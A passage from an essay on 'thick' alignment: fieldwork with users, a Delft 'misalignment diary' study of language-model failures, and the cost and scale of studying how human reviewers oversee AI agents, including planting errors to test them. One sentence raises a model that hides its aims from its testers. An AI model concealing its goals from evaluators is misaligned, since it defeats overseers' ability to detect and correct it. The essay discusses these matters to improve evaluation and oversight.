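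Nelson's definition describes a way of analysing systems but doesn't specify when a system is aligned, so a developer could agree with all of it and still not know what to do. Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 single messages that mention self-harm, and the model responds well to 990. Under thick alignment, the company would first find out from counsellors and consenting users how people in distress use the chatbot. It might learn that many never mention self-harm, but chat every night for weeks and then one evening ask who would look after a cat. The testers would have to write long conversations like that and run the test again.

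The company would also have to look at its own incentives. If the product team earns a bonus when conversations get longer, it has a reason to resist a model that suggests phoning a friend. Somebody needs the authority to overrule the team, which testing the model can't provide.

Thick alignment doesn't replace thin alignment, because engineers still have to change how the model behaves. It also wouldn't help much with a model that hides its aims from its testers, since even an excellent description of the users wouldn't reveal those aims.

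Nelson cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent because it included a programme of research on ethical, legal and social implications. When a Chinese scientist later edited human genes, the international community condemned it almost at once, which she credits to the years of earlier discussion. She concedes that the discussion didn't stop him, so the case is better evidence that such discussion helps people respond quickly than that it prevents harm.

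### Misalignment diaries

A small study led from Delft University of Technology comes close to testing this approach. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers from various disciplines to keep a "misalignment diary" while using language models in their work. They received a form two weeks before a workshop. Whenever a response didn't fit the situation, they were to record what they had wanted, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how things turned out. Then, in four workshops of about three hours each, the participants discussed why these moments mattered and designed ways for users to respond.

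Many of the entries described familiar faults, such as invented authors or code fixes that didn't work. Others would be harder to find with a standard test. One participant asked for publications about movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. Another asked a model how to protect people from distress during a study. Its answer included the objection that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's focus on lived experience. The objection sounds considerate, and someone writing a benchmark from a list of forbidden topics might never think to test for it.

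This diary entry identifies a hazard, and a developer could design a test to measure how often it occurs. She could write 50 requests for help with studies of vulnerable people, have members of a research ethics committee judge the model's answers, and count those that recommend recruiting someone in crisis.

Arzberger and colleagues instead asked what users might do for themselves. Participants sketched a world map showing where an answer's material came from, sliders for balancing one value against another, and a "shut-the-fuck-up button". They found it hard to get from a bad answer to a practical design. Nobody built the features, so the study can't show whether they would help. There is also the question of who should do this work. One participant didn't want to learn tricks for writing better prompts, and Arzberger and colleagues insist that developers remain responsible for their systems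 even when users help to correct them.

A diary's main weakness is that people can record only the failures they notice. A researcher who doesn't check an invented source will have nothing to write down. The silent defects that got past the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* would be missing from a diary too. An empty diary may mean that the model worked well or that its user was too busy to check the output.

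### Time, money and scale

Fieldwork is slow, and a company may replace a model before an ethnographer has finished writing about it. It is too late to start if the release is next Thursday. But the company in the example will probably still take reviewers away in release weeks when it has a new agent, so it could keep the fieldworker's findings and repeat only the test. Some methods, like the diaries, are fairly quick. The problem also depends partly on who sets the timetable. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that when developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement favours fast, quantitative methods over slower social ones.

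Caroline Green asked Nelson what she would tell companies that think all this will slow them down. Nelson answered that they need people to adopt their products, and that distrust gets in the way. She added that constraints can encourage invention, as basketball's three-point line gave Steph Curry a way to excel. The point about trust is stronger, but people use plenty of products they don't trust, and a company that is behind its rivals may care more about short-term results.

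Whether fieldwork is worth the money depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the two months with the reviewers and the follow-up test cost £60,000. Moving half of the release-week actions would prevent 3.125 misses a month, or 37.5 a year, so the study would pay for itself within a year if the average miss cost more than £1,600. It wouldn't be worth it for an agent that occasionally pays a £290 insurance claim twice, but it probably would be for one that can expose a hospital's records.

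A cheap test can also waste money. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, counts an evaluation as suitable only if it provides enough information about the risk. For cyber operations, that includes allowing for the human factor. But a company that cuts the budget too far may end up with what *Studying People to Study AI* calls "human-washing", where researchers involve a few people for appearances. A two-day visit by an ethnographer before a release would be an example.

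Scale is the hardest objection to answer. A large company may have hundreds of teams reviewing agents, and one fieldworker can get to know perhaps two of them, which isn't enough to generalise from. But she can tell the company what to look for in the other teams' records. If the reviewers she observes approve actions in six seconds during a release and forty seconds otherwise, the company can search every team's log for the same pattern.

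It should then plant errors in some of those teams too, because Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews suggested that no single behaviour reliably distinguishes good oversight from bad. A reviewer who takes six seconds may have stopped reading, or she may have seen the same harmless request a thousand times.
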